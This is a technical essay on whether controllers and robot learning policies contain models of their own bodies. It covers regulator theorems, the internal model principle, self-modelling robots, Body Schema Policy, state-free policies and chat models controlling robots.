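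The proof requires optimal decisions, information that arrives at different times, the smallest sufficient memory, and later tasks varied enough that any difference in the posterior changes the best action in at least one of them. Trained networks probably meet few of these conditions exactly. They make mistakes, and ordinary training does little to stop a hidden state from carrying useless information. The theorem also leaves the form of the memory open, so the box's weight could be spread over hundreds of activations. Still, it suggests looking for body representations in agents that learn something about their bodies at one time, need it later for several different purposes, and can't simply measure it again, as a robot could by lifting the box a second time.

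*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) instead repairs the theorem by loosening the definition of a model. Ruffini calls a regulator good if switching it on makes the record of what happens easier to compress into a short computer program. The bigger the improvement, the less likely it is that the regulator and the world share little information. An upper bound on that probability halves with each bit by which the shared information falls short of the improvement. A regulator contains a model, in Ruffini's sense, if knowing the regulator makes a shorter description of the world possible. By that standard, the knee reflex tuned for a 12 kg robot might contain a model of the robot's mass, because its setting reveals something about the mass. Meeting the standard doesn't show whether any part of the robot uses the setting as a stand-in for the mass.

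### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in the 1970s. As Ruffini summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. The original result covers linear systems, and its extensions to nonlinear ones need further assumptions.

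A simple example shows how it works. A motor tries to hold a joint at position 0 while a constant load pulls on it. At each time step,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d,$$

where $x$ is the position, $u$ is the controller's command, and $d = 0.1$ is the load. The controller measures $x$ but not $d$.

If the controller pushes back in proportion to the error, with $u_t = -0.5x_t$, the joint sags permanently. It stops moving when the push balances the load, so $0.5x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.2$. At any smaller displacement, the push is too weak to hold the load. Watt's engine similarly runs permanently slower under a heavier load.

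Now let the controller also keep a running sum of its errors:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + x_t, \qquad u_t = -0.5x_t - 0.1z_t.$$

As long as $x$ is positive, $z$ grows and the push gets stronger. If $x$ and $z$ both start at 0, the joint sags to about 0.17 after three steps and recovers to about 0.02 after ten. In the end $x$ returns to 0 and $z$ settles at 1, where $0.1z$ cancels the load. If $d$ were 0.2, $z$ would settle at 2.

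The sum is necessary because the position reading gives no information about the load once the error is gone. At $x = 0$ the first controller stops pushing, but the joint still needs a push of −0.1 to stay there, so something inside the controller has to sustain that push. A constant load follows the rule that the next load equals the current one. Once $x$ is 0, $z$ follows the same rule, which is the "copy" the principle requires. To cancel a load that rose and fell in a regular wave, a linear controller would need an internal oscillator with the same frequency.

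The argument assumes that the controller must reach zero error across a range of loads. If the load were always 0.1, the controller $u = -0.5x - 0.1$ would remove the error without any memory, because the designer would have built the load into the formula. Training on a single body can likewise build that body's properties into a network's weights. If a small error is acceptable, the first controller is enough, and changing its 0.5 to 1 reduces the sag to 0.1.

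### Does the running sum represent the load?

The running sum $z$ does well on most of the criteria for a representation. Once it settles, it equals ten times the load, and the controller uses it to cancel the load. It can also be wrong in a predictable way. If someone resets $z$ to 2 while the load is still 0.1, the controller pushes as if the load were 0.2, and the joint moves to −0.1 on the next step. If the position sensor gets stuck at 0, $z$ stays at 1 and keeps cancelling the load, but it can no longer respond to changes in the load. It lacks only structure, because the controller can't combine $z$ with anything else to predict a different movement.

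It is less clear that $z$ represents the load in particular. Suppose the motor wears out and each command has half its former effect. The load is still 0.1, but $z$ now settles at 2. So $z$ tracks the size of the command needed to hold the joint still, which depends on both the load and the motor. An experimenter who varied only the load would find that it correlated perfectly with $z$, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that $z$ represents the load.

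*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines the assumptions behind a general version of the principle that doesn't depend on linearity. This version divides the world into an environment that produces disturbances, a "plant" that the controller acts on, and the controller itself. In a robot, the plant is usually the body. One assumption is that the plant and controller don't affect the environment. The weight of a box meets this assumption, but the turning force that gravity exerts on the robot's forearm doesn't, because it changes as the forearm swings.

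This version also assumes that the controller stops responding to its input once the system reaches its target. That is true in the load example, because at $x = 0$ the reading no longer changes anything. But as Baltieri and colleagues point out, a controller must keep responding to hold a noisy system within a margin of error. Controllers for walking robots nearly always have to do this.

With these assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the settled controller models the whole system, including the environment, the plant and the controller itself. It models the system in the sense that its states form a simplified version of the system's states and change in step with them. Proving that it models the environment alone requires the further assumption that each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of everything else. The settled joint meets this assumption, since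 a load of 0.1 always occurs with $x = 0$ and $z = 1$, but Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to justify in general. They also stress that the model is a mapping an outside designer can write down, such as "multiply the load by ten", and need not be a separate mechanism in the controller.

### Beliefs that an observer can always attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives the outside observer a larger role. Its theorem covers every good regulator, including simple ones that seem to have no model, without the strong assumptions of the earlier results.

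They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that operate in discrete steps. The agent has an internal state $m$, which determines its action $a = r(m)$. The environment has a state $y$, and the action changes it to $y'$ and produces a sensor reading $o$. The agent then updates its own state:

$$(y', o) = e(y, r(m)), \qquad m' = g(m, o).$$

An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. For a thermostat, these might be those in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set $R$, a non-empty collection of good combinations that the system never leaves once it is inside.

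From this set the observer can construct a belief map:

$$\psi(m) = \{\,y : (m, y) \in R\,\}.$$

When the agent is in state $m$, the observer describes it as believing that the environment is in one of the states in $\psi(m)$. The belief assigns no probabilities to these states.

For this description to make sense, the agent's beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. If the agent is in state $m$ and the environment is in a state $y$ that the agent supposedly believes possible, the combination $(m, y)$ belongs to $R$. The system never leaves $R$, so the next combination, $(m', y')$, also belongs to $R$, which means that $y'$ is in $\psi(m')$, the new set of states the agent believes possible. This holds for every $y$ in the old set, so the new set includes every state that could follow from the old beliefs, the action and the sensor reading. It may include more, because Virgo and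 colleagues allow an agent to forget. Because $R$ contains only good combinations, the agent can always be described as believing that its goal is being met. The converse also holds, so an agent regulates successfully if and only if it can be described as having such beliefs.

What a controller "believes" depends heavily on the choice of $R$, as the first load controller shows. It has no memory beyond its latest reading of $x$. Suppose the load can be anything from −0.25 to 0.25 and any position from −0.5 to 0.5 is good. One observer might include in $R$ only the settled combinations, in which $x$ is twice the load. On a reading of 0.2, the controller then "believes" that the load is exactly 0.1. Another observer might include every combination of allowed loads and good positions. The system never leaves this set either, because each step halves the position and adds at most 0.25. On the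 same reading, the controller now "believes" only that the load is somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. Both descriptions satisfy the theorem, even though one observer credits the controller with exact knowledge of the load and the other with none.

Virgo and colleagues give a more extreme example, a doorstop. It has a single state, no sensors and no choice of action, but it holds the door open, so the theorem applies. Its belief is always that the environment is in one of the states in $R$. The model of the environment may be very complicated, but the doorstop's state carries no information about the environment. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and who needs those changes to solve the case. Most embodied agents fall between the two. Virgo and colleagues don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is, though one would be useful for comparing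 robots.

The observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. If the agent is the policy network alone, the arm is part of the environment, and the attributed beliefs include beliefs about the arm. If the agent is the whole robot, the beliefs are only about its surroundings. The system's real dynamics have to support these attributions, so they aren't arbitrary, but a given system usually supports many.

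If the robot regulates successfully, the theorem already guarantees a body model of this kind, so showing that one exists in the network isn't a discovery. A discovery has to be a claim that could have been false, such as that a particular group of activations varies with the load and that changing them changes how hard the robot pushes. The theorem doesn't predict either result. It also applies only to deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random ones isn't straightforward.

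### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result that depends less on the observer's choices. They showed that an agent can't achieve a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works, though Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model might suggest otherwise.

A world model here means an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success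 must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent is built or trained.

An experimenter can recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a certain grip, tried from a certain posture, succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter asks the robot to return to that posture and try the grip ten times, and lets it commit in advance to one of two goals: at most $r$ successes, or more than $r$. If $r$ is 6, the better choice is "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance. If $r$ is 7, the better choice is "at most 7", with a 62 per cent chance. A robot that always makes the best choice therefore switches goals when $r$ rises from 6 to 7, and the experimenter can infer that the grip's success rate is roughly between 65 and 74 per cent. With 100 attempts, the switch would narrow the range to about one percentage point.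 Repeating this for every state and action yields the whole model.

Real agents make mistakes, so the switching point is less exact. If $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{p}$ is the extracted estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the 70 per cent grip, the error is at most about 7 percentage points if the agent has $\delta = 0.1$ and can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals. With sequences a hundred times as long, the bound falls to 0.7 percentage points. For an event with a probability of only 1 per cent, the bound at 101 sub-goals is about 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the probability itself. A competent agent can therefore lack an accurate model of rare events, such as an unusual kind of slip.

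The theorem does not cover myopic agents, which optimize only the immediate result of their next action, or agents with a narrow set of goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the policy of even a perfect myopic agent, because one policy can be optimal whatever those probabilities are. The grasping network of Levine and colleagues does only one task and rates each movement by whether closing the fingers immediately afterwards would succeed, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to contain a world model.

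The team also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. This is encouraging, but this environment is much simpler than a robot arm.

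### When the body is part of the environment

In this theorem, the environment is everything the agent's actions affect, including a robot's own body. The state would contain the joint angles and speeds, and the transition probabilities would describe how the arm moves when its motors receive a given command in a given posture. If a robot were general enough to meet the theorem's conditions, its policy would determine a model of how its own body moves.

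That would be a substantial result about bodies, but it wouldn't show that the robot represents the length or mass of its forearm. On a single robot those quantities are constant, and they affect the transition probabilities without appearing in them as separate quantities. One could add the forearm's length to the state and let it differ between robots, but the assumptions would then fail in two ways. First, they require the agent to observe the length directly, when the interesting question is whether it can infer it. Second, they require that the agent can reach every state from every other, but no sequence of movements makes a forearm longer. Permanent damage also violates this second assumption, because a robot with a broken leg can't return to a state in which the leg is intact.

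Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about variables it can't observe. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt may be more relevant to changes in the body. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A longer forearm or a heavier load could be one of those changes, but many robots only have to cope with a few.

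The theorem also doesn't show where in the network the model is. The procedure uses only the policy's behaviour, which Richens and colleagues consider an advantage because it works on systems whose internals are secret. They also say that any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model in its activations, since the policy is a function of those activations. This seems to go further than the proof. The experimenter recovers one probability from the agent's answers to many goals, but the activations produced by any one goal only have to determine the next action. The rest of the information could be spread through the weights. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also pass the test, even though no entry would represent the grip's success rate.

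The theorem also does not show that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. It does give interpretability researchers reason to expect that a sufficiently general robot policy contains information about the body's movements. They would still need to look at the activations to find out what form that information takes.

### The proposal for internal embodiment

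A different argument, from neuroscience, is that AI systems ought to have bodily models. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) make it in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which is about models that handle text, images and video. They distinguish external embodiment, which means interacting with the world, from internal embodiment, which they define as "the persistent modeling of an agent's own internal state". They argue that AI research has concentrated on external embodiment, and that work on internal embodiment has mostly been in soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials.

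The proposed variables include energy, temperature and arousal. In people, nerves carry signals about these from the organs to the brain, which helps keep them within safe limits. An artificial agent would track its own equivalents over time, and these would affect what it finds rewarding. Such variables differ from body parameters because they change constantly, and from posture because they don't describe the body's configuration. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, the press release for a later version of the paper in *Neuron*, widens the idea to signals that track uncertainty, processing load and confidence. A program with no body could have these, because they are states of the software.

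Some robots already do a little of this. A robot can't directly measure the charge left in its battery, so its software often keeps a running total of the current flowing in and out. Like $z$ in the load example, the total preserves information that the latest sensor reading doesn't contain. Kadambi and colleagues are right that some bodily variables need this kind of memory. Others, such as motor temperature, don't need it because a sensor can measure them whenever the controller needs them.

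There is little evidence that AI systems in general need internal embodiment. Most of it comes from human biology, which shows how people regulate themselves but not that a machine must do it in the same way. Kadambi and colleagues showed several models a point-light display, an arrangement of about a dozen dots at the joints of a human figure. One model identified it as a constellation. Newer models did better, but all those tested failed when the picture was rotated by 20 degrees. A UCLA Health release attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also says that newborns, who have had very little experience of moving about, can recognise these figures. Newer models also improved without being given bodies, so the failures may reflect gaps in the models' visual training.

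Kadambi and colleagues cite two lines of work on artificial systems. In one, simulated agents with internal needs helped each other only when the researchers linked their needs, so that one agent's state affected another's. This suggests that linked incentives can produce cooperation, but the needs were only simulated variables, so the result may have little bearing on bodies. In the other, small networks trained to classify images also learned to predict their own activations, which are part of their processing rather than a body, and ended up with simpler weights and better performance.

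Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, also says in the release that internal costs matter for safety, because a system without them has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors or resist manipulation. Kadambi and colleagues present no experiment that tests this claim, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to multimodal language models.

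They do suggest tests for future systems. In one, an agent has to keep its simulated energy and temperature stable while doing a task that conflicts with this, so it must sometimes stop to rest or look for food. This would test self-regulation, but an agent could pass without a persistent model of its internal state. If the simulation supplied an energy reading at every step, the agent might need only a rule to look for food whenever the reading fell below 20 per cent.

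## Robots built with and without body models

Engineers can give a robot a body model, or take away its readings of its own body, and measure how its performance changes. Self-models have helped robots adapt to damage, and building a robot's skeleton into a policy has helped the policy learn from few demonstrations. But a different policy improved greatly when its designers removed its posture readings.

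### Robots that learned their own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and its software started without a description of how its limbs connected.

The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. The software then searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way, and kept 15 candidates. Next it looked for a movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most, and the robot performed it to show which candidates were wrong. After 16 movements, the software took the most accurate candidate and used it to design a gait in simulation. The real robot moved forward with that gait, though not exactly as far as the simulation predicted.

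The software found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs when it chose movements this way, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that chose movements at random. The team then removed the lower part of one leg. The software kept the arrangement it had already found and re-estimated the limbs' sizes. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and the software's estimates of its length were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. Using the revised model, the robot found a different gait and kept moving forward.

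All three versions had a self-model, so the comparison measured how best to learn one. The argument for having one at all was that the robot would need fewer physical trials. Earlier robots had recovered from damage without a model, but they needed hundreds or thousands of physical trials. The Cornell robot replaced most of these with about 250,000 simulations. One practical reason the team used an explicit simulation instead of a neural network was that anyone could look at the simulated body and see whether it was right.

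Lipson later worked on an arm whose self-model was a neural network. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, moved the arm at random in front of five depth cameras and recorded 7,888 pairs of joint angles and body shapes, which took about 17 hours. The network used these pairs to learn a function $F(x, A)$ that gives the distance from any point $x$ to the arm's surface when the joints are at angles $A$. To make the arm touch a ball, a program holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts $A$ to bring $F$ towards zero at points on the ball. It checks for collisions by evaluating the same function at points on the obstacle.

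In simulation, a planner that used the network found paths around a block for 95 of 100 targets, and the arm followed 92 of those paths without a collision. Chen and colleagues also compared two networks that predicted the hand's position. The average error was 1.3 cm for a network trained only on that task and 0.5 cm for one that reused the part of the self-model that processes joint angles. Learning the shape of the whole arm therefore helped to locate the hand.

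The self-model could also diagnose damage. When the team unplugged a motor, its joint stayed at 90° and the arm's shape no longer matched the prediction. A program then searched for the joint angles that best explained the shape the cameras recorded. One angle came out near 90° whatever the command had been, which identified the broken motor. When the team attached a plastic stick to the hand instead, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program attributed the mismatch to a change of shape. Updating the model took fifty new observations and about eight minutes of training. The method assumes that the arm has either a broken motor or a changed shape, but not both.

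*High-Degrees-of-Freedom Dynamic Neural Fields for Robot Self-Modeling and Motion Planning* (2023) removes the need for depth measurements. It defines a self-model as a general-purpose representation of a robot's shape and structure that the robot can acquire and update without human help. The models of both robots count as body representations because they persist when the sensors are off and give results for postures the robot has never tried. But their designers trained them to describe the body and wrote separate programs to query them. Training an ordinary policy rewards only the right action, and these experiments don't show whether it would also produce such a model.

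### A skeleton inside the policy

Designers can also build the body's structure into the policy itself. *Body Schema Policy* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. It builds on Diffusion Policy, a common method for learning from demonstrations, in which a network starts with a random sequence of actions and removes the randomness in steps until the sequence is usable. Diffusion Policy treats each action as a flat list of numbers, which does not show that the elbow lies between the shoulder and the wrist.

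Body Schema Policy gives every joint its own token, a block of numbers that the network updates as it works, and does the same for every link, meaning a rigid part between joints. The tokens connect in the same pattern as the robot's skeleton. In forward kinematics, each link inherits the movement of the one before it and adds the movement of the joint between them:

$$P_{\text{child}} = P_{\text{parent}}\,G(\theta).$$

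$P$ is a 4×4 matrix that describes how a link has moved and turned, and $G(\theta)$ is the movement produced by the joint at angle $\theta$. The policy updates its link tokens by a similar rule, which in simplified form is

$$L_{\text{child}} \leftarrow L_{\text{child}} + L_{\text{parent}}\,G(\vartheta).$$

Here $L$ holds a link's features, and the network computes $\vartheta$ from the joint's token. The engineers specify which links connect, but training determines the rest, including the axis of movement in $G$. So $\vartheta$ needn't equal a real joint angle, and the forearm's token needn't contain the forearm's length. At every step, the network rebuilds all the tokens from the current sensor readings and provisional actions. The tokens therefore can't carry information about the body from one step to the next, and any lasting information must be in the weights.

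Zhang and colleagues tested the policy on nine simulated tasks, such as passing an object from hand to hand and pushing a chair, with about 100 demonstrations of each. Each policy had 270 attempts in all. These are five of the eight policies they compared:

| Policy | Parameters | Body structure built in | Successes out of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body Schema Policy | 35 million | Yes | 221 |
| Ψ0 | 2.63 billion | No | 220 |
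| Patch Policy | 35 million | No | 177 |
| Rodrigues Network | 62 million | Yes | 123 |
| Diffusion Policy | 84 million | No | 111 |

Ψ0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a network pretrained on images and text. Its developers had also trained it on about 800 hours of human video and 30 hours of humanoid data. Body Schema Policy achieved the same result with a much smaller network and no earlier robot training, though its image encoder was pretrained. Patch Policy uses the same encoder as Body Schema Policy and is about the same size, so neither the encoder nor the size explains the difference between those two policies.

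Building body structure into a policy was not enough to make it good at these tasks. The Rodrigues Network also imitates how joint rotations combine, but it did little better than Diffusion Policy and much worse than Patch Policy. Its published version takes no images, which may have put it at a disadvantage here.

An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system, gives a more direct comparison. On three of the tasks, the full policy succeeded in 75 of 90 attempts. Successes fell to 60 when all the joints shared one summary of the image instead of each retrieving its own details, and to 24 when Diffusion Policy's network also replaced the body schema. This second drop came entirely from two tasks that combine walking with handling objects, where successes fell from 42 to 5 out of 60. On the handover task, the policy did as well without the schema (19 successes) as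 with it (18).

The effect is large, although it comes from only one training run for each version. The replacement network had five times as many parameters, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the effect. But the replacement removed the separate tokens, the skeleton's connections and the kinematic updates together. Giving each joint its own token might have produced much of the benefit without any imitation of forward kinematics.

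Zhang and colleagues also tested the kinematic updates alone. They trained networks to calculate the position and orientation of every link, using only the middle half of each joint's range, and then tested them on the whole range. On all ten robots, the generic networks had at least 11 times the error of the network with the built-in updates. This shows that the updates help calculate forward kinematics in unfamiliar postures, the problem they were modelled on.

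The benefit also appeared on real hardware. In 20 attempts at pushing a trolley or putting rubbish in a pedal bin, the G1 succeeded 16 times with Body Schema Policy, 13 with Ψ0 and 3 with Diffusion Policy. On a simulated Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, Body Schema Policy opened a fridge in 34 per cent of attempts, against 19 per cent for Diffusion Policy and 33 per cent for π0.5, another large VLA. It closed the fridge in only 21 per cent of attempts, but this was the best score of the four policies tested.

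A policy can also get body information from extra training. In a student project, *Body Schema Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Control*, Malviya (2026) trained a network to fill in missing parts of a simulated walker's movements before giving it any task. The network then earned higher rewards for standing than one without this pretraining. However, the comparison run had not finished. The project also had not yet tried other kinds of pretraining, so the benefit may have nothing to do with the body in particular.

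### Separating the robot from the background

A camera image doesn't indicate which parts of the scene belong to the robot. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Grounding Bodily Awareness in Visual Representations for Efficient Policy Learning*, added a training penalty that makes a policy's image encoder treat the robot differently from its surroundings. The encoder divides the image into square patches and computes a list of features for each. A separate program outlines the robot, which identifies the patches that show it. If $q$ is the average of the robot's features, $k^+$ the features of one robot patch, and each $k^-$ the features of a background patch, the penalty is

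$$-\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k^+/\tau}}{e^{q\cdot k^+/\tau}+\sum_{k^-}e^{q\cdot k^-/\tau}}.$$

The penalty falls as $q$ becomes more like the robot patch and less like the background. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the penalty changes with these differences. A matching penalty does the same for the background's average.

Wang and Lin added this penalty to two versions of Diffusion Policy, one built on a convolutional network and one on a transformer, and gave each policy 150 attempts per task in simulation. The transformer version's success at taking the lid off a saucepan rose from 28 to 41 per cent. The convolutional version's success at opening a box rose from 9 to 30 per cent, but it stayed at 71 per cent for closing a drawer and at zero for putting rubbish in a bin. The penalty did not lower the average success rate on any of the eight tasks, though some of the improvements were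 smaller than the variation between training runs.

Adding just any training goal probably wouldn't produce the improvement. Wang and Lin also tested a method that trains the network to reconstruct its inputs, and it did worse than the unmodified policy on five of the eight tasks.

This is a modest kind of bodily awareness. The penalty encourages features that show where the robot is in the picture, which gives some information about its posture but not necessarily about the length or weight of its limbs. The policy also received posture readings from the robot's sensors throughout. The method doesn't mark the outlined object as the policy's own body. The same penalty could be applied to an outline of the saucepan, and that control experiment could show whether picking out the robot in particular helps.

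### A policy without posture readings

Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment in which π0 put a pen into a holder as part of a larger study of what they call the State-free Policy, which receives camera images but no proprioception (readings of the robot's own posture). In their tests on real robots, removing these readings raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent when the height of the table changed, and from 6 to 64 per cent when objects or arms were moved sideways. At the original height and positions, both versions completed every attempt at the three pick-and-place tasks, so the readings gave no measurable benefit there.

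Zhao and colleagues set two conditions for this to work. The policy must output displacements from the hand's current position, and the cameras must show everything relevant to the task. On the single-arm tasks, they met the camera condition with two wide-angle wrist cameras, one above the gripper and one below, each with a field of view of about 120 degrees.

In the pen task, success depended heavily on the choice of cameras. With only an overhead camera, the policy succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts at new heights and 13 per cent with the holder in new positions. Adding the two wide-angle wrist cameras raised these figures to 98 and 58 per cent, and removing the overhead camera then raised both to 100 per cent. Wrist cameras move with the hand, so if the table and hand are both 10 cm higher, they record nearly the same image as in training, while an overhead camera records a different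 one.

This policy needs the position of the hand relative to the pen and the holder, which the wrist cameras supply better than the joint sensors do. The experiment therefore replaced one source of information about posture with a more suitable one, and did not change body parameters.

It also doesn't show that posture readings are harmful in general, since the demonstrations all came from one table height. Random errors of up to 5 cm were added to the height readings during training so that the policy couldn't rely on them so closely. This raised success at new heights to 63 per cent without removing the readings. Collecting demonstrations at heights from 75 to 84 cm raised it to only 12 per cent.

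### The software beneath the policy

The State-free Policy outputs displacements of the hand, which lower-level software must convert into joint rotations. Zhao and colleagues don't name this software, but on an ordinary arm it would use the link lengths. The posture readings in their experiments also included the height of the hand, which joint sensors don't measure and robots normally calculate from the joint angles and link lengths. So the robot very probably contained an exact kinematic model even after the policy stopped receiving posture readings. A controller could in principle do without one by moving the joints slightly and measuring where the hand went, but that would be an unusual way to run a commercial arm.

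Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that has to do more of this work itself, because it receives only images and outputs joint rotations. It still succeeded every time at the original table height but failed every time at new heights and positions. The flat arm from earlier, with its 25 cm forearm, shows why. With the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, turning the elbow by 2° moves the hand nearly 1 cm back towards the shoulder. With the elbow at 0°, the same turn raises the hand by nearly 1 cm. At a new table height, the wrist cameras show a familiar image while the arm is in an unfamiliar posture, so the rotation that was right in training moves the hand in the wrong direction.

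At the original height, each image corresponded to roughly one posture, so a fixed association between images and rotations could be enough. To succeed at other heights, the robot needed kinematic information, which the lower-level software provided. The conversion wasn't sufficient by itself, since a version that output absolute hand positions also failed at every new height. A policy that received accurate joint angles and saw enough varied demonstrations might learn the conversion, in which case the kinematic information would be inside the network.

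Other systems also divide control between a policy and a separate controller. The policies of Wang and Lin send hand poses to standard controllers. Five of the eight tasks use inverse kinematics, and the other three use operational-space control, which normally accounts for the arm's mass as well as its geometry. Body Schema Policy outputs joint positions for the G1, but separate whole-body controllers keep the robot upright. Zhang and colleagues report that the schema helps less when the lower controller accepts abstract codes instead of commands for particular joints.

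### Chat models at the controls

A general-purpose chat model has not been trained on the specific robot it is asked to control, so it must get information about the robot's body from another source. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study published by Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected twelve such models to robots through several interfaces. Most of the tests were in simulation, and where balance mattered, the simulator paused while the model generated its next command.

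| Robot and interface | The model's output | What produces the movement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, direct control | Low-level motor commands | The motors | No model stood the robot up |
| Quadruped, programming | A controller in Python | The controller | The best models balanced it for nearly two seconds |
| Arm, direct control | Displacements of the hand | Lower-level control of the joints | 0 to 5.5% of tasks completed |
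| Arm, supervising a VLA | Approval or correction of proposed actions | The VLA and lower-level control | Far better than direct control, but worse than the VLA alone |
| Quadruped, steering | Walking and turning speeds | A pretrained gait policy | Best score 54 out of 100 |

Even when the chat model controls the arm directly, other software handles the geometry of the joints. In the steering tests, the gait policy coordinates the legs and the chat model only has to choose where to go, so a good score is not evidence that the chat model has any information about the legs.

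The prompt can also supply information about the body. Berman and colleagues used templates that included details such as the number of joints, the robot's mass and the limits on force. When they shortened the conversation history to test how much the models relied on it, they always kept the first ten turns, because models that lost the first one stopped following basic conventions and repeated themselves. For most models, removing much of the later history made little difference. Some of the information a chat model needs to operate a robot is therefore in plain text that an inspector can read, but the text doesn't show whether or how the model uses a detail such as the stated mass.

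A gait policy can't make every decision about the body. One steering task had walls with gaps of different widths, to test whether the models had a usable idea of the robot's size. The overall score combines this task with ten others, so it doesn't show whether they did. In a test on a real quadruped, researchers drew a mark in the centre of the camera image, and a model judged that a small rubbish bin to the left of the mark was out of the way. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. The model may have misjudged where the bin was or failed to account for the robot's width.

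Knowledge of the task is easier to separate from control of the arm when a chat model supervises a VLA. On familiar tasks, the chat models interfered and made the VLA perform worse. On three new tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone, the strongest chat model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a significant share by correcting the VLA's proposals. This suggests that a chat model can contribute useful judgement about a task while another network supplies most of the motor skill.

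### What success rates leave open

Body information can be useful, but that doesn't make a built-in body model necessary. Ψ0, which has no such model, matched Body Schema Policy on the simulated tasks, but it used far more parameters and training data. Earlier robots recovered from damage by trial and error, but they needed many more physical trials. In both cases, the body model saved resources, but a system without one could still succeed by using more.

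Success rates are even less informative about what an ordinary policy has learned. From its video and robot data, Ψ0 may have learned something like the schema that Zhang and colleagues built by hand, or it may have learned many responses that work without one. Either could produce 220 successes in 270 attempts. Diffusion Policy's low score is just as ambiguous, because a network can contain accurate information about the robot's limbs and still fail to turn it into the right movement.

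## What happens when the body changes

If a robot's policy stores an estimate of the robot's body, changing the body should make the estimate wrong. Suppose someone replaces a 25 cm forearm with a 30 cm one, and the policy plans each reach from the stored length without visual feedback. The hand will stop 5 cm past the target. If the policy can update its estimate, the error will shrink over the next few reaches. Refitting the old forearm will then cause the opposite error, with the hand at first stopping 5 cm short.

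If a policy corrects the hand's course with each new image, a longer forearm may change the hand's path but not where it ends up.

Most experiments report only whether the robot kept working, which doesn't show how it coped with the change. A robot that keeps walking with a load on its back may have updated an internal estimate of its weight, or its gait may already have been stable enough to carry the load. A delay before it recovers doesn't distinguish the two, because even a robot that stores nothing needs a few steps to regain its balance after stumbling. If the robot falls, starts again and does better, that is stronger evidence of an update, because a policy without memory would tend to repeat the mistake.

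Seeing a policy make an error and then correct it isn't enough to determine what the policy has stored. The motor controller that keeps a running sum of its errors recovers from a new load of 0.1, and if someone then removes the load, the joint jumps to −0.1. The controller without the sum shows neither the correction nor this after-effect. But the sum doesn't track only the load, because wear in the motor also changes it.

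How a policy gets information about the body also matters. Designers can supply a description of the body as an input, the policy can infer the body from its recent history, or it can act on current sensor readings without encoding the body. If designers supply a description, an experimenter can change the body without updating it, which should cause a specific error if the policy uses the description. A policy that relies on history needs time to gather evidence after a change.

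### Inferring the load from half a second of walking

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) taught a 12 kg four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to infer its circumstances from its own movements. How a joint's actual movement differs from the policy's command depends on the robot's load, the strength of its motors and the ground under its feet. A short record of commands and movements therefore contains information about all three.

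The team trained the system in simulation, where the true values are available. There are 17 of them: three for the mass and its position on the robot, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground. A small network compresses these into a code of eight numbers, and the walking policy receives the code along with its current sensor readings and its last action. The two networks train together, so the code comes to hold whatever helps the robot walk. On a real robot the 17 values are unknown, so another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the code $\hat{z}_t$ from the last 50 sensor readings $x$ and actions $a$, which cover half a second:

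$$\hat{z}_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1}).$$

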